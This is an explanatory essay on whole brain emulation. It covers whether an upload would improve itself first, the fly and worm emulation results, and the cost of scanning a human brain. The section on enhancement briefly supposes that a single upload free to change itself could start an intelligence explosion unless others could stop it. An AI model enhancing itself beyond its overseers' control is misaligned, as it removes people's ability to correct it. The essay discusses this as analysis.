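# Whole brain emulation as a route to superintelligence: the bottlenecks, and whether uploads would improve themselves first

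## What an upload is and why it might improve itself first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into a computer. Engineers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on hardware powerful enough for it to think and act as the original person would. The running model is called an upload, or an "em", the economist Robin Hanson's shorter term. Nobody has made one from a human brain, and the most advanced work so far is on the fruit fly.

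Some writers expect uploads to lead to superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest (cited in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*). In one version of this view, an upload would first work on raising its own intelligence. It would finish quickly by outside clocks, and would then far surpass biological researchers. Whether that is right depends partly on engineering and partly on what the upload wants, two questions that are easily confused.

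### From a brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, divides the job into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. These stages can be split further into five steps.

Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals that stop its structure from changing. They then cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope, which can pick out single synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). Next, software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. The map doesn't show how strongly each cell responds to its inputs, so modellers must estimate such properties from molecular labels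 or from recordings of living brains. A computer then runs the model, updating the state of every model neuron from moment to moment. Finally, engineers give the model a robotic or virtual body and an environment, so that it can perceive and act.

Slicing the brain destroys the original. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) also describes a gradual method, in which tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time. Chalmers, a philosopher, thinks an upload would probably be conscious and is unsure whether it would be the same person. But the argument about self-enhancement depends only on what an upload could do and would choose to do.

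### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom define it formally. The brain has a state x(t) at time t. A rule f turns that state and the current input I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. The model is a simulation of the brain if, starting from a similar state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F also matches f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the model reproduces the brain's internal state changes as well as its outputs.

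No model could match the original brain's behavior exactly for long, because brains are probably chaotic, so two nearly identical starting states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between a simulation and an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none. The term "upload" is used more loosely elsewhere. The online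 essay *3. Uploading*, for instance, allows for an upload built from large amounts of statistical data about a person, which would be a simulation in the sense used here.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the brain's neurons. They also grade models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity to learn. A model that meets their minimum is only a candidate emulation, and its faithfulness is measured separately.

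An emulation's parts correspond to parts of a brain. This matters for self-enhancement because someone can change a receptor or add neurons and expect roughly the kind of effect that the same change would have in tissue. The diary model has no such parts to change.

### Faster, more numerous, or better at thinking

The guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that are beyond other animals.

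An upload could reach the first form just by running on better hardware. In Bostrom's illustration, quoted in the notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Copying the upload would produce the second form. Neither requires knowing how to improve a mind. Self-enhancement here means the third form, in which the upload changes its own brain model so that it thinks better.

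The three are good for different jobs. According to the guide, someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one. Large groups also have worse problems. A commenter on the guide counted significant advances per scientist and reported a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed how badly science absorbs its own results, but others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Copies of one person, with shared goals and habits, might well fix a problem of organisation, but they would run into harder problems just as everyone else does.

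Bostrom also holds that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. So an upload that was merely fast might use its extra time to work out how to think better.

### The case for enhancement first

No single author seems to have set out the whole argument. Assembled from several, it runs like this:

1. An upload is software, so the upload or its operators can edit it, copy it, test the copies and restore an earlier version.
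2. Greater intelligence helps with every later task.
3. The preparation takes little time by outside clocks.
4. Therefore an upload should enhance itself before it does ordinary research, meaning work on any problem other than its own abilities.

The three premises are empirical, although nobody can test them on a human upload yet. The conclusion is advice, so to forecast what uploads *would* do, one must also assume that an upload cares enough about its later tasks to alter its own mind for them, and that whoever controls it lets it do so.

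The idea that an upload would edit itself is old. *Upgrading*, a March 1999 post to the Extropians mailing list, describes its writer's plan to reprogram the visual cortex to model neurons instead of light, then look for brain modules that perform searches and give them more power. The writer would make backups first and operate on a duplicate.

Forum user SteveG (2015) made a fuller case in *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, offering it as a hypothesis to test. SteveG guessed that anything close to a whole brain emulation would soon choose to become something else because of what SteveG called its malleability. An engineer could make any neuron in an emulation fire at any time, or change what the mind finds pleasant by setting the number of receptors on a cell. Adding tissue in software would also avoid two difficulties of adding it to a living brain, which are restoring the blood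 supply and weaving long fibres into a tangled net. After enough changes, SteveG argued, the emulation would become neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's principles without copying an individual.

But an upload that is easy to change may still be hard to improve. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that building an emulation takes little understanding of how the brain as a whole works, because a database of its parts and the local rules by which they interact could be enough. That makes an upload easier to build, but leaves its builders with very little idea of what to change. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a way of building intelligent systems "extendible" if doing the same thing better yields a more intelligent system, and says brain emulation is not obviously extendible. Past a certain point, a better emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same brain. Chalmers does think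 emulation could help indirectly, through faster hardware, modified brains, or what researchers would learn from running and inspecting emulated brains.

SteveG relied on the last of these. Experiments on emulated tissue would be so easy to run that a single set of commands could start thousands or billions of them, and SteveG expected this to lead quickly to a much better understanding of how structure produces function. SteveG called it a matter of instinct whether that understanding would allow people to design better minds. The step from understanding to design seems to be the weakest in the empirical half of the argument, and methods that search for improvements without first understanding the brain are meant to avoid it.

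The premise that intelligence helps with everything comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's proviso, which later retellings often drop, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

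An upload starts out as intelligent as the person it was copied from. Good's argument starts with a machine well above that level, so the upload must somehow get there before the argument applies. Good also thought that designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the brain, thought, or both. Copying a brain postpones that work but doesn't remove the need for it.

Self-improvement could stall even above the human level. Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would level off at about 21%. Chalmers finds steeper returns more plausible, and notes that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed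 would still have some of the same effects. A mind that gets better at programming also need not get equally better at settling social problems, and no one has shown that an improvement would help with every later task.

**Time.** A speed-up is the number of times faster than a biological brain an upload runs. At a speed-up of 1,000, a subjective year (a year as the upload lives it) takes about nine hours, and a century of preparation takes about 37 days. That sounds decisive, but it isn't quite. Suppose a research problem would take the unimproved upload W subjective years, preparation takes P subjective years, and the enhanced upload works m times as productively. Then enhancing first is quicker only if

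P + W/m < W, or equivalently P < W(1 − 1/m).

If a problem would take ten years and preparation would double productivity, preparing first saves time only if it takes less than five years. The speed-up does not appear in the formula because it shortens preparation and research by the same factor. An upload with one modest problem to solve should perhaps start on it without preparing first.

Time in the outside world matters in other circumstances. If the upload's rivals are biological, they make only five weeks of progress during its subjective century of preparation. If its research depends on laboratory work that it can't speed up, it has about 80 subjective years to spare during a month-long experiment. The premise is also more persuasive for an upload with an open-ended list of problems, since W is then very large. How long preparation would take is a separate question, and the estimates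 are rough.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, a paper about whom to upload first, think it likely that emulations would "quickly evolve or be modified" into superintelligence, and later call this inevitable. Their reasons are that an upload would have perfect memory, very fast thought and access to the internet. Perfect memory is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the emulation is indistinguishable from the original brain, because a faithful copy of a forgetful person would also forget. Speed and internet access would make an upload fast and well informed, which is not the same as making it better at thinking. They also don't claim that an upload would choose to enhance itself before doing anything else. When they describe an upload at work, they picture many fast copies as a very large team of scientists working on the same problem.

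SteveG comes closer to saying what uploads would choose, writing that an emulation with some control over its own make-up would consider improving itself. The example is that hardly anyone would put their upload through vascular dementia if they could edit it out, but wanting to avoid dementia is a much milder wish than wanting a redesigned mind. SteveG also asks whether uploads might avoid improving themselves, but doesn't answer.

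Much of SteveG's case concerns the motives of "the Boss", an outside owner who runs emulations for profit, rather than those of the uploads themselves. The Boss would want workers who produce more and focus better, and would prefer workers to whom it owed no ethical obligations, so it would have strong reason to alter emulations. It would have less reason to make an emulation generally wiser, or to let it spend subjective decades on its own development before starting work. An economy of heavily modified uploads, if it came about, would therefore be poor evidence that uploads enhance themselves first.

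An upload would start with the values of the person scanned, which is why Feygin and colleagues devote most of their paper to choosing that person. They want someone compassionate and mentally healthy and, if there are no other safeguards, someone experienced in AI research who understands the risks. A person like that might well hesitate before editing their own brain. Chalmers judged that an intelligence explosion would most likely fail through lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, leaned the other way, calling emulation "not a stable resting point". The answer may depend on how many uploads there are, since a single one that wanted to change itself, and was free to, could be enough to start the process unless others could stop it.

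## The fruit fly: the furthest that brain emulation has got

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has the largest brain that researchers have mapped in full and then run as a computer model. It has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. Nobody expects a model of such a small brain to redesign itself, but it shows which steps of emulation already work and how closely a model with the right wiring behaves like the animal.

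The work rests mainly on two connectomes. FlyWire maps the brain of an adult female and has 139,255 human-checked neurons. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues added a male connectome in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, and has about 166,700 neurons.

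### From tissue to wiring diagram

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the male study, shows how much labour was involved. The team ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months. Each shaved the tissue with an ion beam and imaged the surface underneath. This produced a three-dimensional picture of 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, made up of 160 trillion points spaced 8 nanometres apart.

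The team traced the neurons through this picture using flood-filling networks, which start at a single pixel and find all the others in the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Correcting the software's mistakes took the equivalent of 44 years of human work.

The team traced nearly every neuron but far from every connection, so "complete" describes its list of neurons better than its list of connections. Its software detected 312 million sites where a neuron receives a signal and missed roughly a fifth of the real ones. Only 40.1% of the detected connections have a checked neuron at both ends, which gives the 125 million connections that Januszewski and Jain report. Most of the others end on loose fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. By the usual measures, this is as good as earlier connectomes or better, and the gaps may do little harm if they weaken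 all connections about equally.

A modeller also needs to know whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets, which depends largely on the chemical transmitter it releases. Electron microscope images don't show the transmitter directly, so a classifier predicts it from the appearance of each synapse.

### From wiring diagram to running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the FlyWire map into a working model with 127,400 neurons. Each one is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, among the simplest models that still produce spikes. Its voltage v follows

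dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,

which means that the voltage leaks back towards its resting level V_rest while incoming signals g push it up or down. The resting level is −52 millivolts and the time constant T is 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

When a neuron fires, it raises g in each of its targets if it is excitatory, or lowers g if it is inhibitory, by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. The change fades over about 5 milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron needs either simultaneous input through roughly 160 excitatory synapses or a steady stream of smaller inputs to fire.

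The 0.275 is the only number the team tuned. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. The other values came from earlier experiments, the connectome or the transmitter predictions.

Deciding whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory involves more guesswork. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. Glutamate can do either in a fly, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the whole brain. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead, bitter tastes stopped suppressing feeding in the model.

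Computing power isn't a serious obstacle at this scale. The original model took about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate each second of fly time. The hobby project described in boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) runs the whole male nervous system with the same kind of neuron at 1.46 times real speed on a single consumer graphics card.

### What the model got right

Shiu and colleagues tested the model mostly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. In the model, switching on the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. So the result depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the tuned number.

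The largest test used optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter neurons so that light switches them on. The team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in living flies and in the model. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis lift, and 10 of those did in living flies. So did 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would not.

That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. This is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in a later company announcement, which Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reposted. But only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model was right on 91% of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, and on 84% of those outside this test.

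Predictions that contradicted expectations are better evidence. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, known as Ir94e, attracted flies to food. The model predicted that they would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses, so the map alone suggests that both would activate it. The model predicted that only one would do so strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this.

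The model missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Shiu and colleagues think the model missed this because every neuron in it is silent until something stimulates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which appears to work through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can act at a distance from the synapse.

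Nearly all these tests measure whether a neuron becomes active or a movement happens. The team warns that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. An upload would need to be much more accurate, since a person whose neurons were all active on the right occasions but at the wrong rates might not think coherently.

### Eon's fly and its borrowed legs

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana. It stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. People on social media called it an uploaded fly, and in its announcement the company credited the behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits.

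Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is far more careful. The company had combined several published models. The brain model is by Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body.

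In a living fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, whose circuits help to coordinate the legs. FlyWire covers only the brain, so Eon's team took the activity of a handful of descending and motor neurons and passed it to separate controllers, which had learned to move the body by imitating real flies.

| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What Eon's team added |
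|---|---|---|
| Walking | A speed signal from one type of descending neuron | The coordinated leg movements |
| Turning towards food | Activity in two types of steering neuron | The rule for how sharply that activity turns the body |
| Grooming | Activity in grooming neurons when virtual dust touches the antennae | The movements of the forelegs |
| Feeding | Activity in MN9 when the fly tastes sugar | The link from MN9 to the feeding movement |

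Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from the positions of its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that the brain model only had to operate the controls at suitable moments. Shiu's bodiless model had already produced the signals for feeding and grooming, and the team set by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. The visual system was also running, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected behaviour. Escape from a looming object worked only in the bodiless model.

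Eon's account gives no measure of how closely the embodied fly matches a real one, and reports no test with shuffled wiring, the most convincing check on the original brain model. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, raised this problem in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying that any random network attached to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly.

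Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that the worry is realistic. They connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour however it is produced. The fly body learned to walk under the control of the worm model. The parallel with Eon is imperfect. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon describes imitation learning and hand-set links. Either way, realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is accurate.

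The fly's wiring may still make a useful controller. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly connectome as the network that controls a simulated fly, and trained it by reinforcement learning. The network learned several kinds of movement with less practice than the alternatives they tried. This is a good result for neuromorphic AI but weaker evidence about emulation, because the training supplied behaviour that an emulation should get from the brain.

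Shiu agreed with some of the criticism, telling The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* asked the field to agree on definitions and tests before making such announcements. Eon's fly isn't an upload in the sense used here, if only because it doesn't copy any particular fly. Its brain and body came from two different flies, and its walk came from imitating still others.

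The male connectome could remove part of the problem. It includes an intact neck, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs, and a model could use the fly's own nerve cord in place of trained controllers. Nobody has yet shown that such a model walks properly. In the boat.horse project, software combines the activity of the leg motor neurons into one speed for each side of a small walking machine. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists other projects that use the male connectome to play Doom or trade Bitcoin. Since flies do neither, the developers must have decided what the neurons' activity would mean.

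### Why the wiring is not enough

The nematode *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Nobody has emulated the worm yet, which suggests that a map isn't enough. One of the best recent models, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. The map doesn't include the strengths of the synapses, so the model's builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

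The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Randi and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe. The experimenters activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from the ones the anatomy suggested, partly because worm neurons also communicate through neuropeptides released outside the synapses. No wiring diagram shows these routes, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

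It is also hard to tell from two wiring maps which differences between them would change behaviour. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both behave normally. Male and female flies court and fight differently, although only 12% of the neurons in the male brain show differences in wiring, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

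Recordings of neural activity can settle some of this, ideally if they come from the same animal as the wiring map. Shiu and colleagues had to check their model against other flies. The larval zebrafish is better suited to this because it is transparent, and researchers have recorded more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons at once. Januszewski and Jain report a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from one fish. The recording method captures only about one image per second and misses individual spikes.

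Zebrafish also provide some of the best evidence that wiring can help predict neural activity. Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled about 3,000 neurons in the part of the brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady, using the wiring of a single fish and what was already known about its cell types. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This result and the work on the fly's feeding circuit suggest that wiring explains a good deal where signals pass quickly through synapses along a well-studied path. It seems to explain less where slow chemical signals are important, as they probably are in mood and motivation.

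The fly model leaves out nearly all such signals. It has no hormones or neuropeptides, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters, although they act largely by changing how other neurons respond. It also ignores the shapes of neurons and the direct electrical connections between them, which the microscope images don't show. As a result, the virtual fly has no hunger, and a meal would not make it less interested in sugar. An upload with the same omissions would be a poor guide to what the original person wanted, including whether they wanted to enhance themselves.

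### A fly that cannot learn

Brains learn partly by strengthening and weakening their synapses, a capacity known as plasticity. Shiu's model has no plasticity because its connection strengths are constant. Zanichelli and colleagues require full plasticity, including the growth and loss of connections, for even a minimal emulation. The fly model doesn't meet that standard, however accurate its predictions are.

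A model with fixed synapses could still remember things briefly, because a loop of neurons can keep itself active after a stimulus has gone, but the memory would last only as long as the activity. A fly tracks which direction it is facing with a circuit that works in roughly this way, and a similar model has reproduced that circuit.

Now suppose that engineers scanned a scientist and built an upload with the same limitation. If the scan captured the strengths of the synapses, the upload might have all the scientist's knowledge and skill, but it would not acquire any more. It could run an experiment and understand the result, but it would forget both as soon as its attention moved on. Written notes would help, but it would have to reread them each time, and it could never become practised at a technique that the scientist hadn't already mastered. It could not do any research that needs months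 of growing familiarity with a problem.

Improving itself would be harder still. The upload would need to remember what it had changed and how it had thought before, then learn to use any ability it gained, since extra neurons would help little otherwise. Outside engineers could alter the upload and keep the versions that did better on tests, but that wouldn't be self-improvement.

Adding plasticity requires knowing the rules by which synapses change, but a scan of a dead brain records only their state at death. Researchers can sometimes work out the rules by combining the map with other data. Januszewski and Jain describe a study that did this for a circuit in the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, though it covers only one well-studied circuit.

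A small error in a learning rule can also grow with everything the upload experiences, and could end in lost skills or value drift, whereas a fixed connection that is slightly too strong stays that way. Shiu and colleagues ran their simulations for one second at a time. An upload that spent a subjective century preparing itself would need its learning rules to stay accurate for about three billion times as long.

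## The human brain: what scanning and running it would take

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and about 30 million times the volume. Volume determines how long the imaging takes, and the number of neurons determines how much tracing and correcting is needed. The number of synapses, somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, determines how large a computer the model needs. The table shows how far each step has got, with most figures taken from Zanichelli and colleagues.

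| Step | Best result so far | What a human brain needs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving | Reliable processing of slabs about 1 mm thick | About 1,200 cm³ of tissue, with almost nothing lost at the cuts | About 90 cuts across the whole brain |
| Imaging | About 1 mm³ of human cortex | 1.2 million mm³ | About a million times |
| Storing | Several exabytes in a large data centre | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes raw, or 16 to 22 exabytes compressed | A few times, with compression |
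| Proofreading | 104 neurons in the first release of the largest human dataset | 86 billion neurons | About 800 million times |
| Inferring function | About 100 human neurons recorded at once | 86 billion, or a way to infer their behaviour from a scan | Recording them all is probably impossible |
| Running | 86 billion simplified neurons, 65 to 119 times slower than life | A faithful model at a useful speed | Unknown, because nobody knows how much detail is necessary |
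| Checking | Tests on about 70,000 zebrafish neurons | A test that can tell one person from another | No agreed test |

Money could close some of these gaps but not others. Preserved tissue doesn't change, so engineers can image it for as long as they like, with as many machines as they can afford. They can't do this with a living brain, because it changes while they scan it.

### Preserving and imaging the tissue

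Researchers usually preserve an animal's brain by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels as they kill it. Doing the same to a person would raise legal problems, and waiting until after a natural death gives the tissue time to decay. Neither problem arose with the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped, because surgeons had removed it while treating a patient's epilepsy.

The brain's size is also a problem. The usual methods work well on slabs about 1 mm thick, and larger brains are harder to cut cleanly. A human brain is about 93 mm high, so even slicing it along its shortest dimension would take about 90 cuts. Software would then have to match every nerve fibre across each cut, and the thinnest fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that emulation would require handling much larger volumes than ordinary neuroscience, with far less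 tolerance for damage.

Microscopists need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across to make out synapses. At 10 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, capture 100 to 200 million voxels per second. One microscope would need 190,000 to 380,000 years to scan the whole brain. Finishing within a decade would take 19,000 to 38,000 microscopes, which fits the published estimate of 30,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. An advanced microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, so 30,000 microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

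X-ray scanning is much faster but produces blurrier images. A collaboration called SYNAPSE, which uses about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), has reached a speed of 1 mm³ per minute. At that speed, a human brain would take a little over two years to scan, and the group aims to cut this to about 70 days. But the scans have a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to show where cells lie and which regions connect, but not to pick out individual synapses.

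Expansion microscopy may be the best compromise. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, stretching it in each direction, sometimes by 16 times or more, so that an ordinary light microscope can see finer details. One version, LICONN, resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. It captures about 17 million voxels per second, roughly a tenth of the speed of the best electron microscopes, but on a standard and fairly cheap instrument. It can also label chosen proteins in the same tissue, which shows directly whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, whereas the fly's modellers had to infer this from the predicted transmitter. Nobody has tried expansion microscopy on anything close to the scale of a human brain.

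### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. One estimate puts the world's digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes, so the images of one brain would take up about a seventh of it.

Storage is the bottleneck that existing technology comes closest to solving. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without making it harder to reconstruct the neurons, which would reduce the images of a whole human brain to about 20 exabytes. Large commercial data centres already hold up to several exabytes each. Moving the data also looks manageable. Imaging the brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression and 5 terabits per second afterwards, while the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider pass on about 400 terabits per second after filtering.

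### Proofreading, and an estimate of $8.6 trillion

A fibre 1 mm long can cross 50,000 images, and a single error by the tracing software can attach it to the wrong cell. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million working years.

The full cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

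That could be too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Correcting just the local branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the mouse cortex, takes about 40 hours. This costs about $400 at $10 an hour, and a laboratory that hires a service may pay up to $1,000. If all 16 billion neurons in the human cortex were as hard to correct, correcting them alone would cost $6.4 trillion or more. But about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small and simple and should be cheaper to correct. Published estimates also disagree. Zanichelli and colleagues cite more than $1 billion for proofreading a whole mouse brain, which is only about $14 per neuron.

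Automation could sharply cut the cost of proofreading. PATHFINDER, a system described in a 2025 preprint, proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons, then uses a second model to identify which of the resulting shapes are plausible. Its developers report that people using it can proofread 84 times as much in the same time, at least on high-quality images. If that carried over to the human cortex, the $400 would fall to about $5 and the $6.4 trillion to about $76 billion, which could be less than the cost of the microscopes.

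Protein barcoding is meant to avoid most of the tracing. Viruses carry genes into the neurons, and each neuron produces its own random combination of marker proteins. If two fragments have the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is missing. The research organisation E11 Bio has used 18 proteins this way in the mouse hippocampus, making automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it is with single-colour labelling.

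Twenty-five markers would give about 34 million combinations. That is far fewer than the number of neurons in a human brain, but two neurons sharing a barcode matters mainly when they also connect to each other. By one calculation, this would affect about 10 million neurons, a small fraction of 1%. Getting the genes into the cells is harder, because the best viruses for injection into the bloodstream reach only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so anyone who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy on nearly their whole brain before dying.

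### From structure to function

Even with a perfect wiring map, modellers would still have to work out how each cell responds to its inputs, which has already proved a serious problem in the worm and the fly. In small animals, researchers can work on this problem by recording from most of the neurons. In people, the best probes have recorded about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

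One proposal is to learn how structure relates to function in animals, then apply this to a human scan. Some evidence suggests this could work. In the mouse cortex, a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength, and electron microscopes can already measure size. Researchers have also used expansion microscopy to see more than 20 kinds of protein in the same piece of mouse brain, which should help them estimate how cells behave.

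The relationship may differ between species, though. Neurons in the macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in mice, and even basic figures, such as the number of synapses per neuron in different parts of the human brain, are poorly known. A rule learned from mice could be slightly wrong in the same direction for billions of human neurons, which would do more damage than random errors that partly cancel out.

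### How much detail the model needs

The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. Levels 1 to 3 represent the brain as mental modules, as connected regions, or as populations of neurons with average activity. Level 4, which includes the fly model, represents individual spikes. Each later level adds more of the cell's machinery. Levels 7 to 9 cover proteins and the complexes they form, level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions.

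A less detailed model, which has a lower level number, takes vastly less computing but more understanding, because researchers have to know how to summarise what the smaller parts do. Most of the experts at the roadmap's workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two thought a simpler model might be enough, and another two suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9, with simpler ones following once researchers had learned what they could leave out.

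AI Impacts (2015) reproduces the roadmap's estimates for the three middle levels. The dates are the roadmap's estimates of the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough computing power.

| Level | What the model adds | Operations per second | Date from supercomputer trends | Date from commodity-computer trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and the changing state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
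| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within the cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The 2019 date was too early. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ operations per second only in the 2020s, and a machine of that class typically costs about $600 million. El Capitan, which runs at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, has enough raw processing speed for level 4 but would have to be nearly 6,000 times faster for level 5 and nearly 6 million times faster for level 6. The roadmap's full set of estimates ranges from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second.

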